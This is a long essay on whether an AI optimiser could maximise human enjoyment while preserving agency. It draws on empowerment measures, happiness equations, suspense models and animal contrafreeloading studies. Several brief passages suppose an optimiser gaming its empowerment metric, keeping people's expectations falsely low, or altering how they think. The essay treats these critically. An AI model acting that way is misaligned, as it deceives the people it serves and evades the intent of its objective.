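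Suppose the restaurant owner can work hard tonight or slack, and that her evenings again score 7 or 3 out of 10 without help. Top-up help that brings every evening to 10 leaves only one possible result, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) makes the same point about an agent whose every action leads to the same next state. Flat help worth 3 points leaves two possible results, 10 and 6, so she has 1 bit. Yudkowsky's money example works like the top-up for anyone who would have earned less than the target.

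These figures depend on what counts as the result. If the result includes the state of the soup, the owner has 1 bit even under top-up help, because she can tell burnt soup from good soup. Klyubin and his co-authors discuss a similar problem. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives the same result if only the page counts, but different results if the feeling of the hand counts too. The formula therefore can't settle the weakest premise in the philosophical argument, that enjoyment ought to depend on her.

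### What chance does to influence

Suppose that, under flat help, luck reverses the result one evening in ten. Hard work then leads to a good evening 90 per cent of the time, and slacking leads to one 10 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. Subtracting this from 1 bit leaves about 0.53 bits, so a one-in-ten chance of reversal removes nearly half her influence, and a one-in-two chance would remove all of it.

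This counts against the chance claim and quantifies the earlier point that an optimiser guided only by agency would reduce the role of luck. It would do so as far as it could without removing options.

Chance reduces people's agency less when they can foresee it. Klyubin and his co-authors note that an agent can gain empowerment by knowing the state of the world. If the owner learned each afternoon whether tonight was one of the reversed evenings, she could adjust her choice and regain her full bit of empowerment. In a real restaurant, she might hear that the fish is off in time to change the menu. Being able to react along the way also helps, and Salge and colleagues cite an example in which feedback raises empowerment. An optimiser could therefore protect agency by giving people early warning, even while leaving a good deal of chance in the world.

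Other people are a harder case. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* extends the measure to several agents, and shows that interacting with an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict lowers one's own empowerment. In the simulations, agents that maximised empowerment avoided collisions simply because others were unpredictable. The guests' freedom to eat elsewhere therefore reduces the owner's agency somewhat, and the optimiser can't maximise everyone's influence at once. Other people's choices remain the best argument for the chance claim, but the uncertainty that comes from sharing a world with them adds nothing to the owner's own agency.

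The figure of 0.53 bits is a capacity, which, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains, describes what is possible over many repeated uses of a channel. On any one evening, the owner has a 90 per cent chance of getting the result she chose. The figure is useful for comparing situations, but it doesn't measure what she has on a single evening.

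A more serious weakness is that empowerment does not measure how much the results matter. Flat help of 5 points would leave the owner with a choice between evenings worth 10 and 8, which still gives her 1 bit. Evenings worth 10 and 9.99 would also give her 1 bit, provided she could tell them apart. A free choice among 1,024 distinguishable brands of soap would give her 10 bits. Klyubin and his co-authors knew about this weakness. In their example, an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash visible to its own eyes keeps both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

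An optimiser could exploit this weakness by moving every result close to the maximum and leaving tiny differences between them. It would then score well on enjoyment and lose nothing on empowerment, although most people would feel that their choices had become trivial. So the measure can detect the complete loss of control under top-up help, but not whether people still have anything important to decide.

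### Machines that try to empower people

Several research groups have trained machines to increase a person's empowerment, usually because this lets the machine help without information about what the person wants. In *AvE* (Du and colleagues, 2020), for example, a robot might calculate that a person would have more influence if two of the doors around her were open. Empowerment takes so long to compute that the robot uses a substitute. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes this substitute as the variance of the states a person would end in if she acted at random. Du and colleagues believed theirs was the first empowerment-based method to succeed with real human users, though it could not outperform an "oracle" that was given the person's goal.

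*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) replaces the substitute with a learned estimate. The assistant learns to make two predictions of the future, one from both its own action and the person's, and one from its own action alone. Its reward is the difference between the two, which is large when knowing the person's action makes the future much easier to predict. Under top-up help the difference would be zero, because knowing the person's action would not improve the prediction.

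Such assistants have a flaw that Salge and colleagues had pointed out years earlier. A machine that maximises empowerment won't steer towards a state that offers few options, even if someone wants to reach it. For example, if a man wants to sit in a small room and read, his assistant may keep opening the door because that gives him more options.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to computer code. The assistant learns from text that people have already written. At each point, its training example is the longest continuation that a language model rates as sufficiently likely, so it learns to write the predictable parts and then stop. The programmer makes the design decisions herself without having to write the boilerplate. This seems a sensible way to help her, but it depends on the language model being unable to predict those decisions. The better the model predicts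 what she will write, the longer the continuations become. If a superintelligence could predict all her design decisions, the same rule would train the assistant to make them for her.

Heitzig and Potham, who work on AI safety, wanted a measure closer to what people mean by power. They ask how many different goals a person could reach, and how reliably, given what she knows and how well she reasons. The robot holds no beliefs about which of these goals she actually has. For each possible goal it estimates V, the probability that she would reach it if she had it. Her power in bits is then:

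W = log₂ (the sum of V^ζ over all possible goals)

With ζ above 1, the measure favours reliability. Heitzig and Potham compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, which have four possible outcomes in all, each with a probability of a half if its toss is chosen. If ζ is 2, a value they suggest, the certain outcomes give log₂ (1 + 1), or 1 bit, and the coin tosses give log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits. The restaurant owner whose evenings are reversed one time in ten has log₂ (2 × 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits. That is higher than her 0.53 bits of empowerment, but chance still reduces her power by almost a third.

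The formula also gives the robot a reason to make commitments. The robot assumes that people plan for the worst action it hasn't ruled out, so it can increase their power by ruling actions out, for example by labelling its buttons correctly or promising to respond to certain commands in certain ways. This gives rule-based help a mathematical justification, because people can do more when they know what a powerful agent won't do.

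Their robot serves many people and isn't allowed to make up for one person's loss with a huge gain for somebody else. In the simplest version, it tries to keep the sum of 2^(−W) over everyone small. Two people with 1 bit of power each give a sum of ½ + ½, or 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the sum is 1/16 + 1, which is slightly worse, even though the pair have twice as many bits in total. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops this part of the design into formal requirements. One is that, for some losses of power, no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for the loss. Another is that power counts for more the sooner it comes.

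Heitzig and Potham are cautious about how far this would work. Their robot maximises power only "softly", choosing better actions more often than worse ones but not always choosing the best, because pushing any formula to its limit is risky. They tested it only in simple situations, such as a small grid of squares, and a superintelligence would be far better at finding gaps in the formula. The robot scores higher when people are in states where they decide more rationally, so it might get the owner to sleep before she signs a lease, or it might try to change how she thinks.

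None of these objectives includes enjoyment. An optimiser that followed one could leave people with many options but little pleasure, so enjoyment needs its own models.

### An equation for momentary happiness

In 2014 the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues published an equation for how happy people feel from moment to moment while they gamble for small rewards. *Stronger coupling of emotional instability with reward processing in borderline personality disorder* describes a version of the task. Players start with 500 points and make 150 choices between a certain option and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of winning. After every two or three choices, they rate their happiness from 1 to 100. The equation predicts the rating after choice number *t*:

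Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all the choices *j* the player has made so far. CR is the certain reward, if she chose it. EV is the expected value, or average payout, of the gamble, if she chose that instead. RPE is the reward prediction error, the payout she received minus the payout she expected. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes recent events count more than old ones. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how strongly she responds to each kind of event, and w₀ is her baseline mood.

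A version of this equation with an added term for gradual drift fits fairly well. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics of depression and anxiety* reports that it explained on average 64 to 69 per cent of the variation in mood in one laboratory group and two online groups, and 47 per cent in a clinical group. Prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values, so disappointment can outweigh the pleasure of having had a good gamble. A player who gambles for 100 points and wins nothing can end up below her baseline mood without losing any points.

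An optimiser can't make people's surprises pleasant on average if their expectations are accurate. For example, a gamble with an equal chance of 100 points or nothing is worth 50 on average. The prediction error, which is the payout minus the expected payout, is therefore +50 half the time and −50 the other half, which averages zero. This holds for any gamble, however generous, because an accurate expectation equals the average payout. Even the vaguely foreseen improvements that Yudkowsky recommends can't beat expectations on average if people judge correctly how good such improvements tend to be.

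An optimiser could get round this by keeping the owner's expectations too low. If she expects 40 and receives 50 on average, she gets 10 points more than she expected, but only until she notices. To make the effect last, the optimiser would have to keep misleading her, and false expectations would make her worse at running her own life. An honest optimiser therefore can't make her pleasant surprises outweigh her unpleasant ones for long.

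In this equation, receiving 50 points for certain adds 50 × w₁ to a player's mood, while the fair gamble adds 50 × w₂ on average because its prediction errors cancel out. The gamble therefore produces higher average happiness than the certain reward only if w₂ is larger than w₁. Stronger reactions to surprise (a larger w₃) produce bigger ups and downs but don't change the average.

All this assumes that good and bad surprises have equal weight. If people felt bad surprises more strongly, every gamble would make them less happy on average, and if they felt good ones more strongly, an honest optimiser could use uncertainty to make them happier on average. *Between Pleasure and Contentment* uses evolutionary simulations to study why creatures might differ in their sensitivity to good and bad turns of events, so equal weights can't be taken for granted.

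The optimiser can still act on the other terms by supplying larger certain rewards or better gambles, and the effect need not fade. If γ is 0.8, a reward of 10 after every choice builds up to a steady total of 50, multiplied by its weight, for as long as the rewards continue. The optimiser could also try to raise the baseline, w₀. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats w₀ as a person's happiness set point and tests whether it is associated with symptoms of depression. The equation contains no maximum, but this is weak evidence that happiness has none, because researchers fitted the equation using a game with small prizes.

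Bigger prizes may also not help. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the size of a reward from its probability. Happiness followed errors in people's estimates of the probability, which help them learn, rather than errors about the size of the reward. The probability errors also average zero once the estimates are accurate. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that unequal results lowered average happiness, even when the inequality favoured the person reporting their happiness. Luck that affects people separately makes their results unequal, which is a further disadvantage of leaving enjoyment to chance.

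The equation has no term for who made the choice. If a person and the optimiser would pick the same gamble for her, the equation predicts the same happiness whoever chooses, so it can't show whether people enjoy a result more when they brought it about.

### How much suspense one question can supply

Surprises that cancel out on average can still be enjoyable. A tennis fan may love a match in which her hopes rise and fall all afternoon, even if her forecasts were accurate throughout. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) presents an economic model of this enjoyment. In the model, surprise is the distance between a person's current belief and her previous one, and suspense is greater when her next belief could differ a lot from her current one.

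Suppose the restaurant is up for a prize and the owner gives it a probability *p* of winning. News arrives in stages until she knows the result. If she updates her beliefs correctly, the expected total of the squared changes in her belief is *p*(1 − *p*), however the organisers release the news. Successive changes in a well-calibrated belief are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final belief, which will be either 0 or 1. Ely and his co-authors call this total a "budget of variance". (They add up the changes for both possible results, which doubles it.)

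With *p* = 0.5, the total variance is 0.25. The organisers can use it all at once by opening the envelope, or spread it over *T* periods. If suspense in each period is the square root of that period's variance, spreading the variance evenly gives suspense of √(0.25/*T*) per period and 0.5√*T* in total. That total is 0.5 for one period, 1 for four and 2.5 for twenty-five.

If the budget is spread evenly over four periods, the first hint should move the owner's belief that she will win to either 75 or 25 per cent. If it moves to 75, further good news raises it to about 85 per cent, then 93, then 100. At each of these three steps, a plot twist could instead make losing more likely than winning. The chance of a twist is about 15 per cent at the first step, 9 at the second and 7 at the third. The twists become rarer but larger, as they do in many detective stories.

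The budget limits how much a correct belief about one question can be expected to move, but not how many periods the news takes or how many questions there are. By the formula, suspense about a single prize would grow without limit as the organisers divided the news into smaller pieces. Ely and colleagues call this "unappealing" and suggest dividing the total by √*T*, where *T* is the number of periods, which keeps it at 0.5. They also consider a penalty for length, since a novel or a match can be too long. An optimiser would do better to keep supplying new questions that people care about, and the model sets no limit on how many it could supply.

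With three periods and even odds, the most surprising way to release the news settles the result early half the time. Those evenings have a total surprise of 0.5 and the others have 1, for an average of 0.75. Announcing the result at once would give only 0.5. If an optimiser dropped the dull evenings, people would learn to expect a late reversal and it would no longer surprise them. An optimiser that wanted people to enjoy surprise would therefore have to let some evenings be less exciting than others. This slightly supports the limit claim, but only for single evenings, because including the dull ones raises the average. Maximum suspense doesn't need dull evenings, since every possible course of events supplies the same amount.

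There is some evidence that the definitions describe real people. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested the definition of suspense with a game based on blackjack, and the results supported it. *Unscripted Drama* (Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues, 2020) studied television audiences for English Premier League football over nearly 50,000 minutes of play. Suspense, surprise and "shock" (the gap between the current odds and those before the match) partly explained how many people were watching. However, audience figures measure what people choose to watch, which isn't quite the same as what they enjoy.

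Everyone in this model is a spectator, but the restaurant owner also acts, and her control over an evening reduces the suspense she can feel about it. The table combines the suspense model with the earlier calculation of her empowerment, assuming that she works hard and learns gradually, over four periods, how the evening will turn out.

| Chance that luck reverses the result | Empowerment | Budget of variance | Greatest possible suspense |
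|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.25 | 1.00 |

For a single yes-or-no result, more suspense means less control. An optimiser might still add some luck to her evenings because she enjoys it, and the first 10 per cent of luck would produce more than half the available suspense, but it would also reduce her agency. The chance claim, that agency requires uncertainty, therefore gets the relationship backwards.

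The optimiser may not need to trade the owner's control for suspense. It could give her full control of her kitchen and let her get suspense from football, which she never controlled. Ely and his co-authors cite a survey in which American adults spent about a fifth of their waking hours on entertainment. They also think very high stakes spoil the fun, as when someone awaits the result of an operation. Suspense is therefore a reason to leave the outcomes of matches and novels uncertain, but not a good reason to do the same with people's health.

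### Why evolution would make happiness fade

In Rutledge's equation, a steady supply of larger rewards makes someone happier for as long as it lasts. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker give a reason to doubt that this would hold over a lifetime. They treat happiness as a measuring tool that evolution gave people for ranking their options. Collins explains in *The evolution of happiness* that their argument starts from limits on how much happiness people can feel.

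To see why such a constraint matters, suppose a restaurant owner reads her nightly takings from a gauge with ten marks. If the gauge covers $0 to $10,000, the marks are $1,000 apart, and she can't see whether a new fish dish raised her takings from $2,100 to $2,300. If it covers only $2,000 to $3,000, the marks are $100 apart and she can. A gauge with few marks is most useful when its marks cover the results that are currently likely. Once her usual takings reach $6,000, the range has to move up, after which an ordinary night again reads near the middle.

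Rayo and Becker find that the best happiness function works in much the same way. It measures success against a reference point that moves with new evidence about a person's prospects. That evidence includes her own past results, which explains why people get used to good things, and other people's results, which explains why they compare themselves with their neighbours. Happiness then varies a lot in the short run but keeps returning to its long-term average.

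If this is right, and an optimiser improved people's circumstances but left their minds alone, they would enjoy each improvement for a while and then get used to it. Their average enjoyment would stay well below the maximum because they adapted, not because the optimiser was respecting their agency. This wouldn't satisfy the limit claim, because the optimiser could do nothing more for them and so wouldn't be holding anything back.

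An optimiser able to alter minds might raise people's long-term average happiness and leave the ups and downs as they are, so that a bad evening felt pleasant and a good one felt wonderful. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people to reproduce, and Rayo and Becker's argument doesn't require the average to stay at its current level.

This could have a drawback if feeling has a maximum and people can distinguish only a limited number of levels of it. Suppose the optimiser moves every reading on a ten-point gauge into the range from 8 to 10. The owner would be happier, but she could learn much less from her feelings about whether the new dish was a good idea. At a constant 10, she could learn nothing from them. She would then be worse at steering her life unless she had another guide to what was going well, such as better records or better judgement. This argument for the limit claim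 is based on how feelings work and doesn't rely on any principle about fair help. It fails if the optimiser can give people a wider range of feeling or finer distinctions within it, and Rayo and Becker's model gives no reason to think that a superintelligence couldn't.

An optimiser that respected agency would presumably make such a change only to people who understood it and asked for it. Those who refused would keep their evolved average and enjoy their lives less than if they had accepted.

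## Controlled experiments on effort, uncertainty and control

Rutledge's equation predicts the same happiness whether a person picks her own gamble or someone else picks it for her. Experimenters can test whether people and other animals are indifferent in this way by offering them the same reward with and without work.

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky repeats a claim from a commentary in *Evolutionary Origins of Morality* that, other things being equal, organisms prefer rewarding themselves to having a caretaker reward them. The commentary called this the Premack principle, but Yudkowsky thought the real principle was quite different. He couldn't tell whether the result was bogus, a misremembered citation or a consequence of the principle that he had missed. If the claim is true, even a hedonist optimiser has a reason to let creatures look after themselves.

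### Working for food that is already free

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied something close to this, called *contrafreeloading*. An animal contrafreeloads when it works for food even though identical food is freely available in a dish nearby. Standard theories of learning and foraging imply that it shouldn't, because it could get the same food with less effort.

G. D. Jensen reported the behaviour in 1963 after an experiment with about 200 rats. The rats learned to press a bar for food, and then for one day could either press the bar or eat from a dish. Jensen concluded that rats prefer pressing. Taylor objected in *A limitation of the contrafreeloading phenomenon* (1972) that only rats that had already pressed the bar more than 640 times got more than half their food from it.

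Taylor gave 25 hungry rats more training than that and much more time to choose. Each rat earned 1,000 pellets by pressing a bar. It then spent 20 minutes a day, for 15 days, in a box with the bar at one end and a dish of 300 pellets at the other. The rats slightly preferred the dish on the first day, and the preference grew. Only three of the 25 preferred the bar. Of 25 thirsty rats offered water instead of food, none preferred the bar, and by the end they were taking about 95 per cent of their water from the dish.

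Taylor thought Jensen's overall results looked much like those from his own first day, so a single day of choosing may overstate how much rats like to work. But Taylor's rats never stopped pressing altogether. Most pressed more as each session went on, perhaps because they were less hungry by then.

That guess fits the main review of the subject. Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, found that animals contrafreeload less when they are hungrier and when the work is harder. Animals also contrafreeload most when the sights and sounds that come with the work change by a moderate amount, rather than very little or a great deal.

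More recently, researchers have asked owners to run the experiment on their pets at home, where the animals aren't starving or confined to a bare box. Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, predicted that most cats would prefer to work for their food. Of the 20 cats enrolled, three refused to eat anything from the food puzzle during training. The other 17 had ten trials each, with half the food in the puzzle and half on a tray of the same size. No cat ate more from the puzzle than from the tray, and eight ate less than a tenth of what the puzzle held.

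Dogs were slightly more willing to work for food. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, gave 38 dogs a choice between a tray and a "snuffle mat", which hides dry food among strips of fleece. Each dog had ten meals, each split evenly between the tray and the mat. Thirty of the dogs went to the mat first at least once, but 22 went to the tray first at least eight times out of ten. Only one dog, Karma, went to the mat first that often. If every dog had chosen at random, about two of the 38 would be expected to do the same, so Karma's result is only weak evidence that some dogs prefer to work for food.

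In these designs, the owner collected whatever food remained when a meal ended and gave it to the animal in its usual bowl. A cat that ignored the puzzle still got the puzzle's food, half an hour later. Taylor did something similar in training, when he fed each rat 12 grams of chow a day minus whatever it had eaten in the box. This is top-up help, like the $250 in Yudkowsky's example. Work could change when and how these animals ate, but hardly how much, so we can't tell from these experiments whether they would have worked harder if their work had made more difference.

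Parrots come closer to liking the work. Smith, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, tested eight kea, a species that plays throughout its life. Each bird chose between a cup with a lid, which it had to pop off, and an open cup. When both cups were empty, the birds chose the lid about two-thirds of the time. The researchers then varied the food:

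| Food under the lid | How often the kea chose the lid |
|---|---|
| Better than the free food | 90% |
| The same as the free food | 44% |
| Worse than the free food | 8% |

When the food was identical, the kea chose the option with the lid slightly less often than chance, so opening it was at most a small nuisance. But hardly any of the birds would give up a better snack to open a lid. If people were like kea, they would happily do things for themselves when they lost nothing by it, but would give up very little enjoyment to do so.

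One kea, Bruce, seems to have cared more about opening lids than about food. In 18 trials, he opened a cup when the same food was available without effort, and in 13 of those he didn't eat the food inside.

The averages in all these studies hide large differences between individuals. In an earlier experiment with the same cups, one of four Grey parrots chose the lid 87 per cent of the time when the food was identical, while the other three chose it between 26 and 36 per cent of the time. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, offered 12 budgerigars containers that were open, covered with wood shavings, or covered with shavings and sealed with plastic wrap. When the birds had not been deprived of food, they went first to the harder of two containers in 31 of 56 choices, which is no better than chance. The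 paper still classes half of them as strong contrafreeloaders because they spent more than half their time at the harder container. That measure is generous, because a bird needs longer to get through plastic wrap than to eat from an open pot, and untrained birds that tried a sealed container usually failed to get any food out of it.

This evidence gives little support to the general claim that Yudkowsky repeated. Some animals prefer to work for food, many will do a little work, and most of the cats and dogs would rather not. By definition, the animals that prefer to work do so while free food is available, so nobody needs to take it away. An optimiser could likewise guarantee people food and let them work for it if they wish, which would satisfy both those who like working and those who don't.

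### Curiosity, play and control

Why an animal works for food it could get free matters more here than how often it does so. Tao and colleagues list five explanations collected by Inglis and colleagues. The animal may have learned to find the task itself rewarding because food so often followed it in training. Training may have left it wary of free food in an unfamiliar dish. It may like any change in its surroundings. It may be gathering information about where to find food. Or it may find the effort itself satisfying. The animal values the work for its own sake only under the last explanation.

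Inglis and colleagues favour the explanation that animals contrafreeload to gather information. In the wild, the best place to feed today may be empty next week, so animals benefit from checking places that are currently worse. A starling that probes the soil while seeds lie in the open is updating its knowledge of where to find food. This would explain why hunger reduces contrafreeloading, since a starving animal can't spare the time to explore. It also fits a finding, which Rothkoff and colleagues cite, that animals contrafreeload less when they can see what a food source holds.

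If this is right, animals respond to uncertainty by working to reduce it, which is poor support for the chance claim. An optimiser could get more effort out of people by keeping them unsure of their next meal, just as it could by frightening them, but it wouldn't follow that they enjoyed being unsure. It could also tell them what they wanted to know, which would give them less reason to go looking.

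They might still want to look, however. The information theory tries to explain why evolution made exploring attractive, but an animal can keep exploring when there is nothing left to learn, just as people keep enjoying sugar when they have plenty to eat. Inglis and his co-authors say that the sights and sounds of working for food are themselves rewarding to the animal. An optimiser that supplied perfect information about everything practical might therefore leave the appetite for exploring unsatisfied, though it could presumably satisfy it with puzzles, novels and unexplored moons.

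The parrot researchers suggest instead that an animal contrafreeloads when it treats a task as play, which would explain why individuals differ so much. If so, the playful kea should work for food they could get free more often than Grey parrots do. With the lidded cups, kea did so more than three of the four Greys. With walnuts, they did so less than the Greys. No kea preferred to crack its own, and the eight of them together chose the nut in its shell only 13 times out of 160, whereas two of five Greys preferred the shell. Smith and colleagues don't claim that play explains everything, and their results suggest that birds differ in which tasks they treat as play.

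The experiments closest to Yudkowsky's remark hold the amount of food constant and vary only whether the rat controls its arrival. The rat either gets a pellet when it presses a lever or gets pellets at the same rate whatever it does. Rothkoff and colleagues cite two studies from the 1970s in which rats preferred the lever, and they connect this preference with how important controlling the environment is to an animal's survival. However, their table of results lists one of the two studies as finding no preference for working over free food, so the evidence is weaker than they imply.

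Even a clear preference for the lever would need careful interpretation, because a lever has a practical advantage over a machine that delivers food on a schedule: the rat can eat when it is ready. The rat also has no obvious way of knowing that a person fills the dispenser as well as the dish. The preference would show that rats like to control when food comes, but not that they mind having a caretaker. A caretaker that supplied levers would suit them well, since they could then choose when to eat.

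People, like some rats, sometimes work for rewards they could have for free. Delgado and colleagues describe an experiment by R. D. Tarte in which younger adults were more inclined than older ones to press a lever for freely available sweets or money. Pressing a lever for a sweet is not much like running a restaurant, so experiments on what people make for themselves are more informative.

### Boxes, paper frogs and Lego

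*The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) begins with the story of instant cake mixes. When manufacturers introduced them in the 1950s, American housewives resisted them because the mixes made baking so easy that their own work seemed to count for little. Manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg, and the mixes then sold better, though Norton and his co-authors say there were probably several reasons for that.

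Their first experiment used a plain black IKEA storage box. The researchers gave some of their 52 participants an unassembled box with instructions, and the rest a finished one to inspect. Each participant then bid the most she would pay for the box. The researchers would draw a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much would buy the box at the price drawn, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the box was worth to her. Builders bid 78 cents on average and non-builders 48 cents, a premium of 63 per cent. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.5 for non-builders.

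In the next experiment, people folded paper frogs or cranes. They bid 23 cents on average for their own, while other people, who didn't know the makers, bid 5 cents for the same objects. Those made by skilled folders fetched 27 cents. Sentiment wasn't the only reason the makers bid more, because makers also expected others to value their work. Another 14 students guessed that others would pay 21 cents on average for their cranes, slightly more than the 19 cents they bid themselves.

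The third experiment tested whether work alone makes people value an object more, or whether the work has to succeed. Each of 118 people, arranged in pairs, received a small Lego set. Some got a finished set, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. Everyone bid on their own set and on their partner's. People who had built a set and left it standing bid about twice as much for their own as for their partner's. In the other two groups, the gap was too small to be reliable. In a final experiment, people who failed to finish building didn't value their work more highly either.

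These results make it less likely that people simply talk themselves into liking whatever they have suffered for, which psychologists call effort justification. The idea goes back to a 1959 study in which women went through an initiation before joining a discussion group. The more embarrassing the initiation, the better they rated a dull discussion. If effort justification fully explained the results, people who built a Lego duck and then dismantled it should have valued it at least as much as those who only built it, because they had done more work. The evidence isn't overwhelming, since the test of whether the gap differed between the three groups only just passed the usual statistical threshold.

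*When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) describes two other explanations that researchers have proposed. People may value what they make because finishing it gives them a sense of accomplishment, or because handling and shaping a thing makes it feel like theirs. If the pleasure comes from ownership, an optimiser could give people things and let them get attached, but if it comes from accomplishment, people have to accomplish something, or at least believe that they have.

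Evidence from children favours accomplishment. In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood found that children begin to overvalue what they make at about five, when they are also forming a clearer idea of themselves. According to Pelled, they concluded from these experiments that ownership probably isn't the main cause and that people see their creations as part of who they are. Researchers have also found the effect in intangible things such as music playlists, presentations and software, so it may well extend to work people do on a computer.

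### What these experiments say about agency

People who built the storage box valued it more, even though they had almost no control over how it turned out. The researchers chose a standard product so that nobody could adapt it to her own taste. Everyone followed the same instructions to make the same plain black box, and their only influence was whether they finished. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people need to direct their own lives.

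An optimiser that cared only about enjoyment could exploit this. It could give the restaurant owner her menu in a dozen numbered steps, with one piece for her to slot in at each. If the IKEA effect carries over, she would like the result better than a menu that arrived complete, even though the optimiser had chosen every dish. Adding the egg to a cake mix works in much the same way. The effect therefore gives a hedonist a reason to leave people tasks, but not the decisions that agency requires.

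The experiments also give little support to the chance claim, because people valued their boxes without seriously doubting that they could build them. However, Pelled reports that success brings a larger psychological reward when the task is harder. Difficulty and uncertainty often go together, but not always. Walking 30 kilometres on a good path is hard for most people, but a fit walker is almost certain to finish.

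Where hard tasks do bring a risk of failure, some people will fail and enjoy the result less, and an optimiser that respects their agency has to allow this. An optimiser with enough foresight might avoid the loss by giving each person only tasks she was going to succeed at, but it would then be choosing her results for her, like the AI that aims for an exact total.

Norton and colleagues measured how much people liked the finished object, which may differ from how much they enjoyed making it. Even the builders rated the box below 4, the midpoint of the scale. Norton and colleagues also cite research in which people rated their jobs both among their least pleasurable activities and among their most rewarding. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola named this kind of conflict in their 2018 review *The Effort Paradox*. They argue that people treat effort as something to avoid, yet value things more when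 they have worked for them.

Because of the paradox, an optimiser needs to know which kind of enjoyment it is supposed to supply. If enjoyment means pleasure from moment to moment, the optimiser might do best to build the box itself. If enjoyment includes satisfaction, people may need to do some tedious work to get it, and the work is then part of how the optimiser gives them enjoyment rather than a sacrifice for the sake of agency. A bid for a storage box doesn't measure how pleasure and satisfaction add up over a whole day. The experiments also didn't let anyone choose whether to build. Many people who would pay an extra 30 cents for a box they had assembled would also pay much more than that to have somebody else assemble it.

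The helpers in these experiments also did very little. They supplied a finished box, but they didn't watch the participant, predict what she would do or step in when she got stuck. To learn how people feel about that sort of help, an experimenter would need to add two groups who both end up owning finished boxes. A machine would complete the first group's boxes at the last step, and the second group's only if they were about to fail. If accomplishment is what matters, people in the second group should value a box less once they learn that the machine would never have let them fail, even if it never had to intervene. This would directly test Yudkowsky's view that people object to what a helper would have done.

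### Would the wish to work survive in a good world?

If people do enjoy things more when they have worked for them, that might be only because they grew up in a world where work was necessary and often the most interesting thing available. In that case, an optimiser that made their world richer might remove the preference it was trying to respect.

In *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, Coburn and Tarte (1976) reared eight rats for 39 days in either impoverished or enriched surroundings. The rats then lived for 25 or 30 days in chambers where they could eat freely or press a lever for their food. Those from impoverished surroundings soon learned to press the lever and went on preferring it, while those from enriched surroundings did not. Pressing a lever may therefore appeal mainly to animals with little else to do. Eight rats can't establish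 much, but the result agrees with the wider finding that animals contrafreeload more when they have been deprived of things to see and hear.

Generations of reliable care may have a similar effect. White Leghorn hens contrafreeload less than the red jungle fowl from which they descend. People have fed cats and dogs for thousands of years, and Rothkoff and colleagues suggest that pets have little need to explore because their owners give them a stable supply of food. If reliable care is the reason, these animals roughly illustrate what could happen to people under an optimiser that never let them down. But breeders have also selected hens to put their energy into growing and laying, which might reduce their interest in foraging regardless of how secure their food supply is. And feral cats, which nobody feeds on schedule, spend almost 90 per cent of their time inactive, according to research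 that Delgado and colleagues cite, so the behaviour of pet cats may be partly natural to cats rather than an effect of having a caretaker.

If comfort would remove people's wish to work, whether an optimiser should worry about that wish depends on one's theory of wellbeing. A hedonist could say it needn't, since creatures that no longer want to work lose no pleasure by not working. A desire theorist would have to ask whether it matters how the desire disappeared. Someone who puts autonomy on an objective list would say that people had lost something whether they missed it or not.

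Losing the wish to work can also be a symptom. Some captive Grey parrots damage their own feathers, which keepers regard as abnormal. In *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage in Healthy and Feather Damaging Grey Parrots*, van Zeeland, Schoemaker and Lumeij (2023) gave feather-damaging and healthy birds a choice between food in a bowl and food they had to extract from a device. The feather-damaging birds spent less time at the device and ate less from it than the healthy birds. So an animal may stop working for its food because its life is full of better things, as Coburn and Tarte's enriched rats perhaps did, or because something is wrong with it. If an optimiser saw people losing interest in running their own lives, it would have to find out which of these was the reason before taking over more of the work.

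## Systems already built to keep people enjoying themselves

Many video games include a helper that tracks how a player is doing, predicts when she will struggle and intervenes to help. It is more attentive than the helpers in the experiments with boxes and Lego.

Games are probably the closest thing we have to a working model of an optimiser's world. The designer controls everything in the game, down to how well the enemies shoot, and wants people to enjoy it. She could let them win at once, but then they would have nothing to do. The comparison is imperfect because most designers work for companies that need to make money. Bored players can also switch the game off, so designers have to keep them interested, whereas people in an optimiser's world might have nowhere else to go.

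### Adjusting the difficulty

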